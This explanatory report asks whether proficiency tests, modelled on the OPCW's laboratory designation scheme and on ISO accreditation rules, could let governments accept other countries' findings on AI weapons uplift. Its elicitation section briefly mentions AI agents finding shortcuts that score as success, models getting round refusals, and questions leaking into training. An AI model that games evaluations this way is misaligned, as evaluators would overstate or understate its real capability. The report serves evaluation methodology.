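# Proficiency testing of national laboratories as a basis for recognizing findings on AI weapons uplift

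## What is a proficiency test, and what would it add to a finding about AI and weapons?

In a proficiency test, an organiser checks several laboratories by sending them the same items and scoring each laboratory's answers against criteria set in advance. Laboratories that analyse blood, drinking water or suspected chemical weapons routinely take these tests, and their scores are one reason a country will accept an analysis it did not carry out itself. Several governments now also run bodies that test artificial intelligence (AI) models, partly to find out whether a model helps people make weapons. Whether other governments can rely on those findings is a newer question.

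Suppose that state A's tester examines a new model and reports that it gives no meaningful help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. State B must decide whether to rely on that report, for instance before it lets its universities and companies use the model. B could repeat the tests, but this takes specialists, money and access to the model, which the developer may not grant. If B instead accepts A's finding without repeating the tests, which is called recognition, it needs some reason to believe that A's tester is competent.

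Britain was in roughly B's position in September 2026. The American developer Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model on 1 September to approved partners only and, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, made clear that no organisation outside the US had access. Later that month, the White House was reported to have asked Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI to keep further models from British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put that interruption at 17 days and note that the British institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. During such a gap, a government can learn about a model's dangers only from the developer or from someone else's tester.

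### Weapons uplift and how testers look for it

Weapons uplift is the increase in a person's or group's ability to make or use a weapon that comes from using an AI model, compared with other available tools. So a model that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already has the textbook. In a February 2026 paper discussed in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues asked whether, for beginners, models "enable humans to perform better than with internet-only resources". An uplift finding is a tester's stated conclusion on whether a given model provides uplift above a set threshold. State A's report is an uplift finding, though its meaning depends largely on where A set the threshold for "meaningful" uplift.

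Testers usually use question sets, tasks that the model does itself, and trials with human participants. A computer can often mark the model's answers to a question set. For example, the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes tests that a second language model scores. In a task, the tester asks the model to do something, such as plan an experiment or analyse genetic data, and judges the result. In a trial, the organisers typically give one group the model and another only the internet, then compare how far each group gets.

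Of these, only the trial measures uplift directly. A tester with question scores or task results must still infer what a person could do with the model from what the model can do, and that inference is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues observed that models were improving on biology question sets, but it remained unclear whether beginners gained anything from using the models.

All of this evidence depends on elicitation, the work of prompting, equipping or training a model so that a test shows what it can do. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the tester phrased the request badly, withheld a tool it needed, cut it off too early, or met a refusal that a more determined user would have got round. Developers know that refusals can affect results. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the US tester had completed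 more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and that developers frequently gave it models with their safeguards reduced or removed. A tester who has only the public version may measure the model's refusals rather than its ability.

A test can easily miss an ability if it includes too few attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at a worrying task in 5% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. A tester who makes ten attempts has about a 60% chance (0.95<sup>10</sup>) of seeing no success. With a hundred attempts, the chance falls to about 0.6%. Both testers could honestly report "we observed no success", but only the report based on a hundred attempts would be strong evidence against such an ability.

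So a poor test tends to understate capability. A test can also overstate it if the model saw the questions during training, a lenient marker passes wrong answers, or an AI agent finds a shortcut that scores as a success. But a tester who reports that a model can do something has a transcript that other experts can examine, while the only support for a report that it cannot is how well the tester searched. The reassuring finding that state B has received from A is of the second kind, which is harder to check.

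### How a proficiency test works

Piyaratanavarasakul and Ekachampaka (2024), in *Comparison of General Requirements for the Competence of Proficiency Testing Provider*, define proficiency testing as "the evaluation of laboratory performance against predefined criteria through interlaboratory comparisons". In an interlaboratory comparison, several laboratories test the same or similar items under agreed conditions and compare results. The comparison becomes a proficiency test when the organiser scores each participant against criteria fixed in advance. Laboratories may also hold a comparison without scoring, to find out why their methods disagree. The joint exercises that national AI testers have held so far are of this exploratory kind, including the one on safety in different languages described in the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI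 models* (2025).

In a simplified chemical example, an organiser prepares three bottles of water, the test items, for each of ten laboratories. One contains a trace of a compound that a nerve agent leaves behind when it breaks down. Another contains a harmless compound that looks similar on the instruments. The third contains only water and is a blank, a test item that lacks the thing being looked for. The organiser knows what it put in each bottle, so it can set the assigned value, the result it treats as correct when scoring the laboratories. A laboratory that finds traces of nerve agent in the blank has produced a false positive, which in a real inspection could mean accusing an innocent country. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty ban on such weapons, requires laboratories to do well in tests of this general kind before they may analyse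 its real samples.

The test in the example is blind because the laboratories do not know what the bottles contain. In a double-blind test, they also do not know that anyone is testing them, because the bottles look like ordinary work. A laboratory that recognises a test can put its best analyst on it and repeat every measurement, so a blind test shows roughly what the laboratory is capable of. A double-blind test comes closer to showing how it performs in routine work.

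ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, lists "evidence of competence" among the benefits of a proficiency test, along with early signs of trouble in a laboratory and education for the participants. It also cites reported laboratory error rates of 0.012% to 0.6% of all test results. A client cannot detect errors that rare from a single report, but the test's organiser can catch some of them because it knows the right answers.

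No such scheme seems to exist yet for AI weapons testing, but one could be built around a round robin, in which every laboratory tests the same AI model. In one respect a model is a better test item than a bottle of water, because the organiser can send out exact copies that do not spoil in the post. If the laboratories use the model over the internet instead, the developer has to keep the version fixed until all of them have finished. The organiser might add a blank, such as a model trained without the relevant biology, to see which laboratories still reported uplift. It might also include a model with a known ability that appears only after careful elicitation, to see which laboratories missed it.

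Two parts of the chemical test design are hard to apply to AI. The organiser of a water test weighs the compound before adding it, but nobody knows how to put a measured amount of uplift into a model, so the assigned value would be in doubt. Double-blind testing also looks difficult because there are few national testers and few developers, and each model has a recognisable style. A tester that received an unfamiliar model outside its usual arrangements would probably guess that it was being tested.

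### Competence, method and honesty

State B may want to know whether State A's tester is competent, whether its method suits the question, and whether it reports honestly. Each of these calls for different evidence, though people tend to call all three "trust". A proficiency test is mainly evidence of competence.

Competence means that the staff can carry out the chosen method properly. The network that the main national testers belong to completed its first guidance on this in July 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers defining what an evaluation is for, keeping model settings and scoring rules comparable, improving elicitation over repeated rounds, and keeping logs that let someone trace a fault. When the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on its own draft guidance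 early in 2026, it described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A foreign government therefore cannot assume that an official tester follows these practices.

State B also cannot always check the work of A's tester by reading it. In the same round of publications, Canada's institute argued for maximum transparency but accepted that evaluators should withhold some details, such as datasets on chemical and biological hazards, because publishing them would help people who want to cause harm and spoil the questions for later use. State B may therefore receive A's conclusion without the questions, transcripts or marking scheme behind it. The best argument for a proficiency test in this field is probably that it would let B see how A's tester performs on items that somebody else chose, without A having to share its files.

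A tester can do everything correctly and still use a method that doesn't suit the question. In a 2025 trial by the organisation Active Site, beginners attempted laboratory work with and without language models, and the models did not clearly help. One common explanation was tacit knowledge, which people gain only through hands-on practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' transcripts and found that the models had also frequently given incorrect advice, while models from 2026 gave better advice. A government that had read the trial as evidence that laboratory work would remain a barrier would have been too reassured. This could happen even if the organisers made no mistakes, because a sound trial of mid-2025 models is a weak guide to a model released a year later. It also offers little evidence about trained biologists.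 A proficiency test might not expose such a mismatch, because participants who all used the same unsuitable question set might all agree and pass.

The US tester's recent history may lead foreign governments to question its honesty. In June 2026 administration officials told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By November officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics feared that someone might alter or mute its findings to suit the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and money. Neither report gives an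 instance of an altered finding. But NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also charges the tester with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and a foreign government may reasonably wonder how that fits with its duty to report dangers in American models. A good score on a proficiency test would not settle the question, because a tester that meant to slant its real findings would have every reason to answer the test truthfully.

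### The national testers at the end of 2026

A national tester is a state body, or a laboratory acting for a state, that evaluates AI models. The US tester is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST in the Department of Commerce. Its remit includes evaluating biosecurity and chemical weapons risks under voluntary agreements with developers. Britain's tester is the AI Security Institute, a directorate of its science and technology department. The US body receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget according to ABC News. This difference raises questions about the US body's capacity, though budget is a poor measure of skill.

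Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members. Its earlier name was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Australia, Canada and Singapore each take part through an AI safety institute, France through its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), and the European Union through the safety unit of its AI Office. The other members are Japan, Kenya and South Korea. China is not a member. A member body may not test for weapons uplift, so a recognizing state would have to ask each one.

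None of these bodies appears to be required to pass a proficiency test. CAISSI's published remit covers guidelines, voluntary standards and evaluations of other people's systems, with no mention of an outside check on its own performance. The network's July guidance is advice written for third-party evaluators. The closest thing to a qualification for testers is a British proposal. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the UK Accreditation Service, which confirms the competence of laboratories in other fields, could certify private firms that evaluate AI models, but they do not suggest that it should examine the AI Security Institute.

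That omission may start to matter abroad. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the institute's expertise to other countries. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says the institute will also publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. A country that accepts the offer and has no tester of its own would be relying on British findings without any score to judge them by.

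## How does the OPCW test and designate its laboratories?

When OPCW inspectors take a sample away from a site, only national laboratories that the OPCW Director-General has approved, or "designated", may analyse it. Many of these laboratories belong to armed forces or defence ministries, including those of China, Iran, Russia and the United States. These governments have little reason to accept each other's chemical analyses on trust, so the scheme is a useful precedent for a state deciding whether to rely on a foreign AI tester.

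The OPCW has tested laboratories on environmental samples, such as soil and water, since 1996, much longer than it has run its other tests. It has a separate programme for biomedical samples (OPCW, 2025), and in March 2026 it completed a second trial test for biological toxins (OPCW, 2026).

### One test from start to finish

The 58th environmental test ran from October 2025 to March 2026. In its call for nominations, the OPCW (2025) told participants to confirm their delivery details and arrange customs clearance before the samples left. Twenty-five states nominated 32 laboratories. Two of these helped run the test. According to the OPCW (2026), a laboratory of South Korea's Agency for Defense Development prepared the samples, and Spain's verification laboratory, LAVEMA, reviewed the answers. Of the rest, 25 took the test for a grade and five took it as an ungraded trial.

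Preparing the samples can take months. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) prepared them for the 56th test, and Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* describes how it built scenarios around suspected releases of chemical weapons and checked the samples repeatedly before shipping them. The preparing laboratory and the OPCW choose the contents together. *Results of LLNL's Participation in the 16th OPCW Proficiency Test* records that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, agreed on the scenario and the chemicals with the OPCW in advance. The chemicals were spiking chemicals, which participants have to find, and background chemicals, which make the search harder.

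*OPCW Proficiency Test* (Konopski, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes the eighth test, held in late 2000, from inside the OPCW's own laboratory. The package contained a water sample, a soil sample and an extract from a wipe, each with a labelled blank. The soil was full of fuel oil, and the water contained polyethylene glycols, a family of common industrial compounds. Staff had to clean up the samples before they could identify the chemicals that had been added for the test, which usually number between four and nine. They worked to the same timetable as the participants, but kept their senior chemist out of the analysis because he had watched another laboratory prepare the samples.

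A participant has 15 calendar days after the samples arrive to send its report. A Dstl scientist told Wired-Gov that this meant "working weekends and long hours". The participant must prove which chemicals are present but does not have to measure their amounts. The OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997) require consistent results from at least two analytical techniques for each identification. A laboratory might use mass spectrometry, which breaks molecules into charged fragments and sorts them by mass, and infrared spectroscopy, which records the wavelengths a compound absorbs.

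The techniques must differ enough to count separately. Under the OPCW's *Revised Standard Operating Procedure for Evaluation of the Results* (1998), two types of mass spectrometer attached to the same kind of separating instrument count as one technique, presumably because a single error could affect both. The laboratory must also include its measurements of the blank and its reference data for the compound, so that an evaluator should be able to follow an "unbroken chain of evidence" from the sample to the conclusion.

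The OPCW replaces each participant's name with a code before the evaluating laboratory sees the reports. Participants must write in English and remove their analysts' names. These precautions matter because rivals often evaluate each other's work. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* reports that a Chinese military laboratory evaluated a test taken by Livermore and 21 other laboratories. The OPCW scheduled another Chinese laboratory to evaluate the 59th test and Livermore to evaluate the 60th.

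The 1998 procedure requires the evaluating laboratory to analyse the samples itself. The laboratory may not ask participants to clarify their reports, and it ignores corrections that arrive after the deadline. Participants then see a preliminary evaluation and discuss it with OPCW staff. For the 58th test, this meeting took place on 10 February 2026, and participants had two weeks to comment and say whether they accepted their grades. In March the OPCW published every laboratory's name and result, with the reason for each lost mark.

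### The 1997 scoring rules and the sixth test

Under the 1997 criteria, a laboratory gains one point for each correct identification and loses one for each spiking chemical it misses. If it reports a false positive, meaning a chemical that is not in the sample and could not have formed there, it fails the whole test, even if it identified every spiking chemical. In a test with seven spiking chemicals, a laboratory that identifies six scores 6 − 1 = 5, and one that reports only the two it is sure of scores 2 − 5 = −3.

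Under the 1998 procedure, a laboratory that finds a chemical but does not provide enough supporting data is scored as having missed it. The procedure also states that a laboratory does not meet the criteria if it reports a chemical that has nothing to do with the aims of the test.

These rules produced harsh results in the sixth test, which ran from September 1999 to January 2000. According to the OPCW's *Evaluation of the Results of the Sixth Official Proficiency Test* (2000), only two of the 24 participants got an A. Four failed, three for reporting false positive or irrelevant chemicals and one for sending no report. A Japanese laboratory identified five of the seven spiking chemicals but failed because it also reported an irrelevant one.

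One of the seven spiking chemicals broke down in the samples, and the laboratory that had prepared them could no longer detect it two days after dispatch. No participant reported the chemical, though four reported its breakdown products. Participants complained, and the Director-General took the unusual step of referring the results to a group of scientific advisers. The group proposed giving one point to the four laboratories that had found the breakdown products and zero, instead of minus one, to the others. The OPCW accepted that decay happens in real investigations and had probably made the test more realistic, but wrote that it "poses a real problem" for rating laboratories and should not happen again.

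The episode shows that an assigned value can be disputed even when the organiser knows exactly what went into the sample. An organiser of AI tests would lack that knowledge and so would probably face more of these disputes.

The OPCW has since revised its evaluation rules several times. It issued a new edition of its internal work instruction in March 2021 (OPCW (2022)), and the version it used for the 58th test dates from April 2025. The published results suggest that the revisions kept the main features of the older system. The OPCW still penalizes missing data as heavily as a missed chemical, and it still fails laboratories that report late. An Indian customs laboratory received an F for this reason in the 51st test, in 2022 (OPCW (2022)). A laboratory may still withdraw with a good reason, and one did so during the 57th test after the samples had gone out (OPCW (2025)).

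Participants now have two weeks to comment on their results, while the 1998 procedure guaranteed only one. The evaluating laboratory's role may have shrunk. In its report on the 56th test, the OPCW (2025) referred to a "final evaluation report" from that laboratory, but for the 58th test it called the equivalent document a "technical review report".

It is less clear whether a false positive still means automatic failure. In the 51st test a Moroccan police laboratory reported seven, but it was a trial participant and was not graded. The OPCW recorded no false positives in the 58th test, but it recorded five "non-scoring" chemicals. A laboratory can report one of these without penalty, and Japan's designated laboratory did so in 2022 and got an A.

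The table shows how participants did in three tests, leaving out trial participants and the laboratories that helped to run each test.

| Test | Laboratories | A | B | C | D | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6th (1999–2000) | 24 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| 51st (2022) | 11 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 58th (2025–26) | 25 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Grades have risen a great deal since 2000, though not steadily. In 2022, 10 of the 11 graded laboratories got an A, a much higher share than in the 58th test. Part of the difference may come from which laboratories took part and how hard the samples were, so a B in one year does not necessarily reflect worse work than an A in another.

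### The 58th test

The 58th test also had seven spiking chemicals, so the 25 graded laboratories could make a total of 175 correct identifications. They reported the right chemical 170 times and missed it five times. The OPCW accepted 147 of the 170 identifications and rejected the other 23 for insufficient data.

Hungary's laboratory is the clearest example. It correctly reported all seven chemicals but got a D because it did not provide sufficient data for any of them. The OPCW has to defend its findings to governments that may dispute them, and an identification without evidence is of little use for that. An AI tester that reached the right verdict on a model but could not produce its transcripts would do badly under the same principle.

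A single chemical accounted for nine of the 23 marks lost to insufficient data. Five of the eight laboratories with a B lost marks only on that chemical, and might have got an A if the organisers had chosen an easier one. Because a test has so few items, the choice of one can affect many grades.

Even so, the grades matched the laboratories' earlier records. Fourteen of the 25 laboratories already held a designation. Eleven of these entered the test with grades good enough to receive real samples, and all 11 got an A. The other three, whose recent grades were too low, all got a B. Among the 11 laboratories without a designation, only Slovakia's got an A. Past performance would not have predicted the results so well if they had depended mostly on luck or on an easy set of samples. This is good evidence that the test measures some lasting quality of a laboratory, but it cannot show how much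 of that quality is skill in chemistry and how much is practice at writing the kind of report the OPCW wants.

Laboratories can improve. The Moroccan police laboratory that reported seven false positives in 2022 took part in the 58th test, again on a trial basis, and correctly identified all seven chemicals with sufficient data. Laboratories from Iran and Spain each got a D in the sixth test, but in the 58th, Iran's laboratory got an A and Spain's helped to mark the answers.

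### What a laboratory needs for designation

One good result does not earn a designation. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists what the Director-General takes into account:

- The laboratory holds accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, or an equivalent. Accreditation is formal confirmation by an independent body that a laboratory is competent for stated tasks, in this case the analysis of chemical warfare agents and related compounds.
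- It has taken at least three of the last five official tests.
- It has performed successfully in its last three tests, which means three A's, or two A's and a B.

The OPCW added the requirement to take three of the last five tests to its criteria between March 2021 (OPCW, 2021) and August 2021 (OPCW, 2021). It seems to apply mainly to newcomers, because the designated laboratories of Sweden and Türkiye had each taken only two of the last five by March 2026 and still had grades good enough for real work. Once designated, a laboratory normally has to take part in a test once per calendar year. It may do so by preparing the samples or evaluating the results, which also earns an A.

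The grade requirement is strict. Bekiroğlu Ataş (2024), who heads Türkiye's designated laboratory, points out in *Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory* that a laboratory may lose credit for only one chemical across three tests, since in recent tests losing one has meant a B. Each test has seven chemicals, so this allows one loss in 21. If a laboratory gets credit for each chemical 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will meet the requirement only about 72% of the time. At 98%, it will meet it about 93% of the time.

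The same calculation works with grades. Suppose a strong laboratory gets an A with probability 0.9 and a B with probability 0.08, independently in each test. It can qualify with three A's, or with two A's and a B in any of three positions:

0.9<sup>3</sup> + 3 × 0.9<sup>2</sup> × 0.08 = 0.729 + 0.194 ≈ 0.92

So it meets the requirement about 92% of the time. A weaker laboratory, with a probability of 0.7 of getting an A and 0.2 of getting a B, meets it about 64% of the time (0.343 + 0.294). A laboratory that gets an A only half the time and a B 30% of the time would qualify about 35% of the time. Three tests will therefore exclude a few good laboratories and qualify some mediocre ones. The requirement is more reliable over a longer period because a laboratory has to keep meeting it.

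The Director-General announced the first seven designations in November 1998, according to the OPCW's *Designation of Laboratories for the Analysis of Authentic Samples* (1998). By March 2026 there were 29 designated laboratories in 24 states, and four of the laboratories were temporarily suspended. Some suspensions are expected even among good laboratories. If all 29 had the strong laboratory's probabilities, about two would fall short at any given time by chance.

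### Suspension, withdrawal and one laboratory's record

A suspended laboratory keeps its designation and can still do other tasks for the OPCW, but it receives no real samples. The OPCW can also withdraw a designation, and a laboratory that stops taking part in the tests loses its designation. Algeria's laboratory was on the list in August 2024 but not in March 2026, although its last three grades had been good enough. The OPCW gives no reason in either list.

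After any error, including reporting a chemical without sufficient data, a laboratory must send the OPCW a report explaining the cause and what it has done to fix it before it may take the next test. The 1997 criteria also allow the Director-General to reconsider a laboratory's approval if the fix doesn't work.

The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2024) shows that Japan's designated laboratory, the Chemical School of the Ground Self-Defense Force, got a C in 2021 followed by three A's in 2022 and 2023, which met the requirement. The laboratory then got C's in the 56th and 57th tests and a B in the 58th, when it failed to report one chemical. Judging by the published grades, it was one of the four laboratories under suspension in March 2026, along with those in India, Poland and Romania.

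Bad luck is unlikely to explain Japan's two C's in a row. The strong laboratory in the calculation above gets a C or worse only 2% of the time, so it would do so twice in a row in about one of every 2,500 pairs of tests. Even the weaker laboratory would do so in only one of every 100 pairs. Something had probably changed, perhaps the staff, the equipment or the kind of sample, but the grades don't indicate which.

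Recovery is slow because a C counts until three newer results have replaced it. With two tests a year, that takes about 18 months for a laboratory that enters every one. Japan's laboratory could use its B as one of the three results, but it then needed an A in both the 59th and 60th tests. The OPCW scheduled the meeting on the 60th test's preliminary results for February 2027, so at best the laboratory would be unable to receive real samples for about two years after its first C.

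Earlier suspensions show that such a setback need not be permanent. After the sixth test, the OPCW stopped sending samples to three designated laboratories that had received a C, in China, South Korea and the Czech Republic. The Chinese laboratory had received an A in all four of its previous tests, according to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Samples* (2000). A quarter-century later, the OPCW chose the same Chinese institute to evaluate the 59th test, and the same South Korean agency prepared the samples for the 58th.

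### Real samples, and how blind the tests are

The official tests are blind, because the OPCW hides the contents of the samples, but not double-blind. The OPCW publishes the dispatch dates more than a year ahead and names many of the assisting laboratories, so participants have time to prepare.

Test samples also arrive in an easier form than real ones. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Sample Proficiency Test exercise* describes test samples that arrive in pairs of containers, one marked as the sample and the other as the blank. Real samples come in sets of three unmarked containers holding the sample, a blank and a control sample, so the laboratory has to treat each as if it might be the real one. Livermore wrote a mock report to see how a proficiency test in this format might work.

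In a real case, according to Bekiroğlu Ataş, the OPCW gives the samples new codes and sends them, with the control and the blank, to two designated laboratories. If both find the same chemical, the result is much less likely to be one laboratory's mistake. Agreement is weaker evidence if both could make the same mistake, for instance because they prepare samples in the same way.

The OPCW can also add known chemicals to the control sample to check a laboratory's accuracy during a real investigation. The laboratory knows that one of the three containers is a control, but not which one. This is closer to a double-blind test than the official tests are.

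Since 2016, the OPCW's *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015) have allowed a laboratory that analyses real samples well to receive an A in the next official test without taking it. The OPCW first checks that the laboratory correctly identified the chemicals in the control samples, that its report met the usual standard, and that the job took at least as much work as a test. Member states adopted the guidelines because compulsory tests had become a heavy burden on laboratories that were already doing real analyses.

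Sixteen of the grades in the March 2026 list came from real work in this way. France's laboratory, for example, had an A in each of its last three results, but only the 2023 result came from an official test.

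## How do proficiency tests help one country accept another's laboratory results?

The OPCW designates each of its laboratories itself. No single body could do this for all the laboratories that test traded goods such as food, medicines and electrical products. Countries accept those laboratories' results on the basis of accreditation, which the OPCW also requires before it designates a laboratory. Proficiency tests are part of the evidence for accreditation, but they count for less there than in the OPCW's scheme.

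### The chain from a laboratory to a foreign customer

Suppose a laboratory in Thailand tests frozen prawns for antibiotic residues, and a German importer wants to rely on its report. The importer has never seen the laboratory, but a Thai accreditation body has, and has confirmed that it is competent under ISO/IEC 17025. The importer knows nothing about the accreditation body either, but accreditation bodies from other countries have evaluated it, so Germany's accreditation body treats the Thai body's accreditation as equivalent to one of its own.

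Until the end of 2025, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran the worldwide arrangement for accepting laboratory results across borders. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) replaced both ILAC and the International Accreditation Forum, which did similar work for certification. ILAC's arrangement became part of Global ACI's, and existing accreditations kept their recognition, according to Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026). Most former members had moved to Global ACI by mid-April. ILAC still exists, partly to protect its mark, which laboratories can probably use until 2029.

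ILAC's rules (2022) required each signatory to treat other signatories' accreditations as equivalent to its own. It also had to accept reports from the laboratories they accredit on the same basis as reports from those it accredits itself, and encourage others in its economy to do the same.

However, the signatories are accreditation bodies, and under its rules the arrangement is not binding in domestic or international law. According to DAkkS, the German accreditation body, mutual recognition follows only if states refer to the arrangement in law, or if the parties to a voluntary scheme refer to it by contract. Global ACI has drafted a clause that regulators can use for this. So even if state A's AI tester were accredited under the arrangement, state B would still need its own rule accepting the tester's findings.

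### How accreditation bodies assess one another

Six regional groups support these evaluations, according to Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026). The evaluation procedures of the Asia-Pacific group, APAC (2026), normally require a new applicant to have operated for at least three years and taken laboratories through a full cycle, from application to renewal. The applicant must also have accredited at least two organisations in each field for which it seeks recognition.

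A team from other accreditation bodies then reads the applicant's documents, interviews its staff and watches its assessors at work in laboratories. It focuses on how the applicant judges a laboratory's competence and does not repeat the laboratory's tests.

Peer evaluation carries a risk that bodies will go easy on each other. APAC avoids appointing the same team leader for two evaluations of a body in a row. It also tries not to choose a leader whose own organisation was recently evaluated by someone from the body under evaluation. A separate panel reviews the team's report before APAC's recognition council decides.

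APAC re-evaluates each signatory at least every four years, or sooner if something important changes. Signatories must report such changes, including changes in their relationship with government. A similar duty for national AI testers would probably have covered the American tester's reported new link to a White House office.

APAC can suspend a signatory, normally for up to six months, or withdraw its recognition. A body that loses recognition also loses its membership and normally must wait two years to reapply. In Europe, the Belarusian accreditation body's membership and signatory status ended in May 2023, according to European Accreditation's *EA MLA report 2023* (2024).

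Political rivals can nevertheless belong to the same arrangement. In July 2026, ILAC's old directory still listed Russia's accreditation service as a signatory for testing and calibration, with a 2017 signing date. That listing does not establish Russia's status under Global ACI.

### What laboratories must do

ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to compare its performance with that of other laboratories where suitable comparisons are available. The laboratory can do this through proficiency tests or other interlaboratory comparisons. ILAC-P9:01/2024, ILAC's policy on the subject, adds that laboratories should use other comparisons only where no suitable proficiency test exists (ILAC, 2024).

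Under the policy, accreditation bodies had to apply this requirement by asking each laboratory for a plan of the tests it would take, and by checking that it had taken part satisfactorily before they granted accreditation. Global ACI has since issued a replacement with the same title, which the Czech accreditation body, ČIA, adopted from 1 September 2026, according to its *Změnový list 08/26 k MPA 30-03-25 ver.2* (2026).

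Under ILAC's policy, a laboratory could group procedures that required the same skills and equipment, then take a proficiency test that covered part of each group rather than a test for every procedure. How often it took tests depended on the risks, including staff turnover, the complexity of the method and how others would use the results. A laboratory that tests AI for weapons uplift would probably need several groups, because running a trial with human participants takes different skills from scoring a question set.

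The words "where available" matter for AI because nobody offers a suitable proficiency test. An AI tester might therefore gain accreditation without ever taking one. The laboratory must still show in other ways that its results are valid, and UKAS (2026), the British accreditation body, mentions reference materials and repeat testing in a draft policy.

A good score alone does not earn a laboratory accreditation. ILAC described comparison with other laboratories as only "one of the elements" by which a laboratory shows that its results are valid. The accreditation body also sends assessors to the laboratory. A proficiency test covers a few items on one occasion, while a visit can reveal an untrained analyst or a badly maintained instrument that happened not to affect those items. A test may in turn catch wrong results that assessors miss because the laboratory's records are in order.

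### What organisers must do

A separate standard, ISO/IEC 17043, covers organisers of proficiency tests. Its final draft, ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2023), requires them to write a plan before a scheme begins, covering the test items, scoring criteria, statistical analysis and precautions against collusion. An organiser may get outside help with making the items, but it must design the scheme, evaluate performance and approve reports itself.

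The organiser must also show that the items are alike and stable enough. If it cannot keep an item stable, it must account for the instability in either the uncertainty of the assigned value or the scoring. This rule addresses the problem in the OPCW's sixth test, where a chemical broke down before participants could find it.

Unlike in the OPCW's tests, participants' identities are confidential unless they agree otherwise. Confidentiality may encourage laboratories to take part and admit mistakes, but a foreign government needs to see a laboratory's score to use it. Participants in an AI scheme meant to support recognition would need to agree in advance to share their scores, at least with other governments.

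New fields may not be ready for proficiency tests. The draft standard says a test needs valid methods, suitable items and enough participants to be commercially viable. Where these are missing, it suggests alternatives, such as a pilot comparison designed like a proficiency test but without scoring the participants.

### What happens after a bad result

A laboratory does not normally lose its accreditation straight away after a bad result. It has to find the cause and correct it, and the accreditation body checks the evidence that it has done so. A laboratory that does badly before its first accreditation can still be accredited, because UKAS's draft accepts satisfactory performance "and/or" suitable corrective action.

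ILAC's policy set no number of failures at which a laboratory lost its accreditation. Each accreditation body had to define how to deal with persistent poor performance. The policy was more lenient than the OPCW's scheme, in which a single C grade leads to suspension.

This leniency is reasonable because even competent laboratories get some poor scores by chance. But it means two laboratories with very different test records can hold the same accreditation, and a government that sees only their certificates cannot tell them apart. If state B cared about a particular kind of error, such as missed dangers, it would have to ask for the scores.

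### How organisers score a numerical result

ISO 13528, the companion standard on statistics, describes several ways to score a result. The most familiar is the z-score:

z = (x − a) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, a is the assigned value and σ is a standard deviation that the organiser sets for the scheme to represent how much results should vary among laboratories that do the work properly. A score between −2 and 2 is acceptable. In either direction, a score beyond 2 but short of 3 is a warning, and a score of 3 or more is unacceptable.

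Suppose a water sample contains 50 micrograms of lead per litre and σ is 4. A laboratory that reports 57 has a z-score of (57 − 50) / 4 = 1.75, which is acceptable. A laboratory that reports 59 scores 2.25 and gets a warning. One that reports 37 scores −3.25 and must take action.

If a competent laboratory's results follow a normal distribution around the assigned value with this standard deviation, about 4.6% of them will fall beyond the warning limit. A laboratory that submits 20 independent results will have about a 61% chance of at least one result beyond that limit. Only about 0.3% of its results will be unacceptable, so an unacceptable score is much stronger evidence than a warning that something is wrong.

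A laboratory's score depends heavily on how the organiser sets σ. The organiser can base σ on what users of the results need, on earlier rounds or on studies of the method. It can also use the spread of the participants' own results, but then a weak group makes the test easier to pass. If the participants' results for the lead sample had a standard deviation of 10, a laboratory that reported 69 would score 1.9 and pass. But as participants get used to a scheme, their results can move closer together, and a laboratory can then score worse even though its accuracy has not changed.

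The z-score ignores how certain the laboratory claims to be. The E<sub>n</sub> number takes this into account:

E<sub>n</sub> = (x − a) / √(U<sub>x</sub><sup>2</sup> + U<sub>a</sub><sup>2</sup>)

U<sub>x</sub> and U<sub>a</sub> are the expanded uncertainties of the laboratory's result and the assigned value. An expanded uncertainty is a margin on either side of a value that should contain the true value with high probability, usually about 95%. An E<sub>n</sub> number is acceptable only if it is between −1 and 1.

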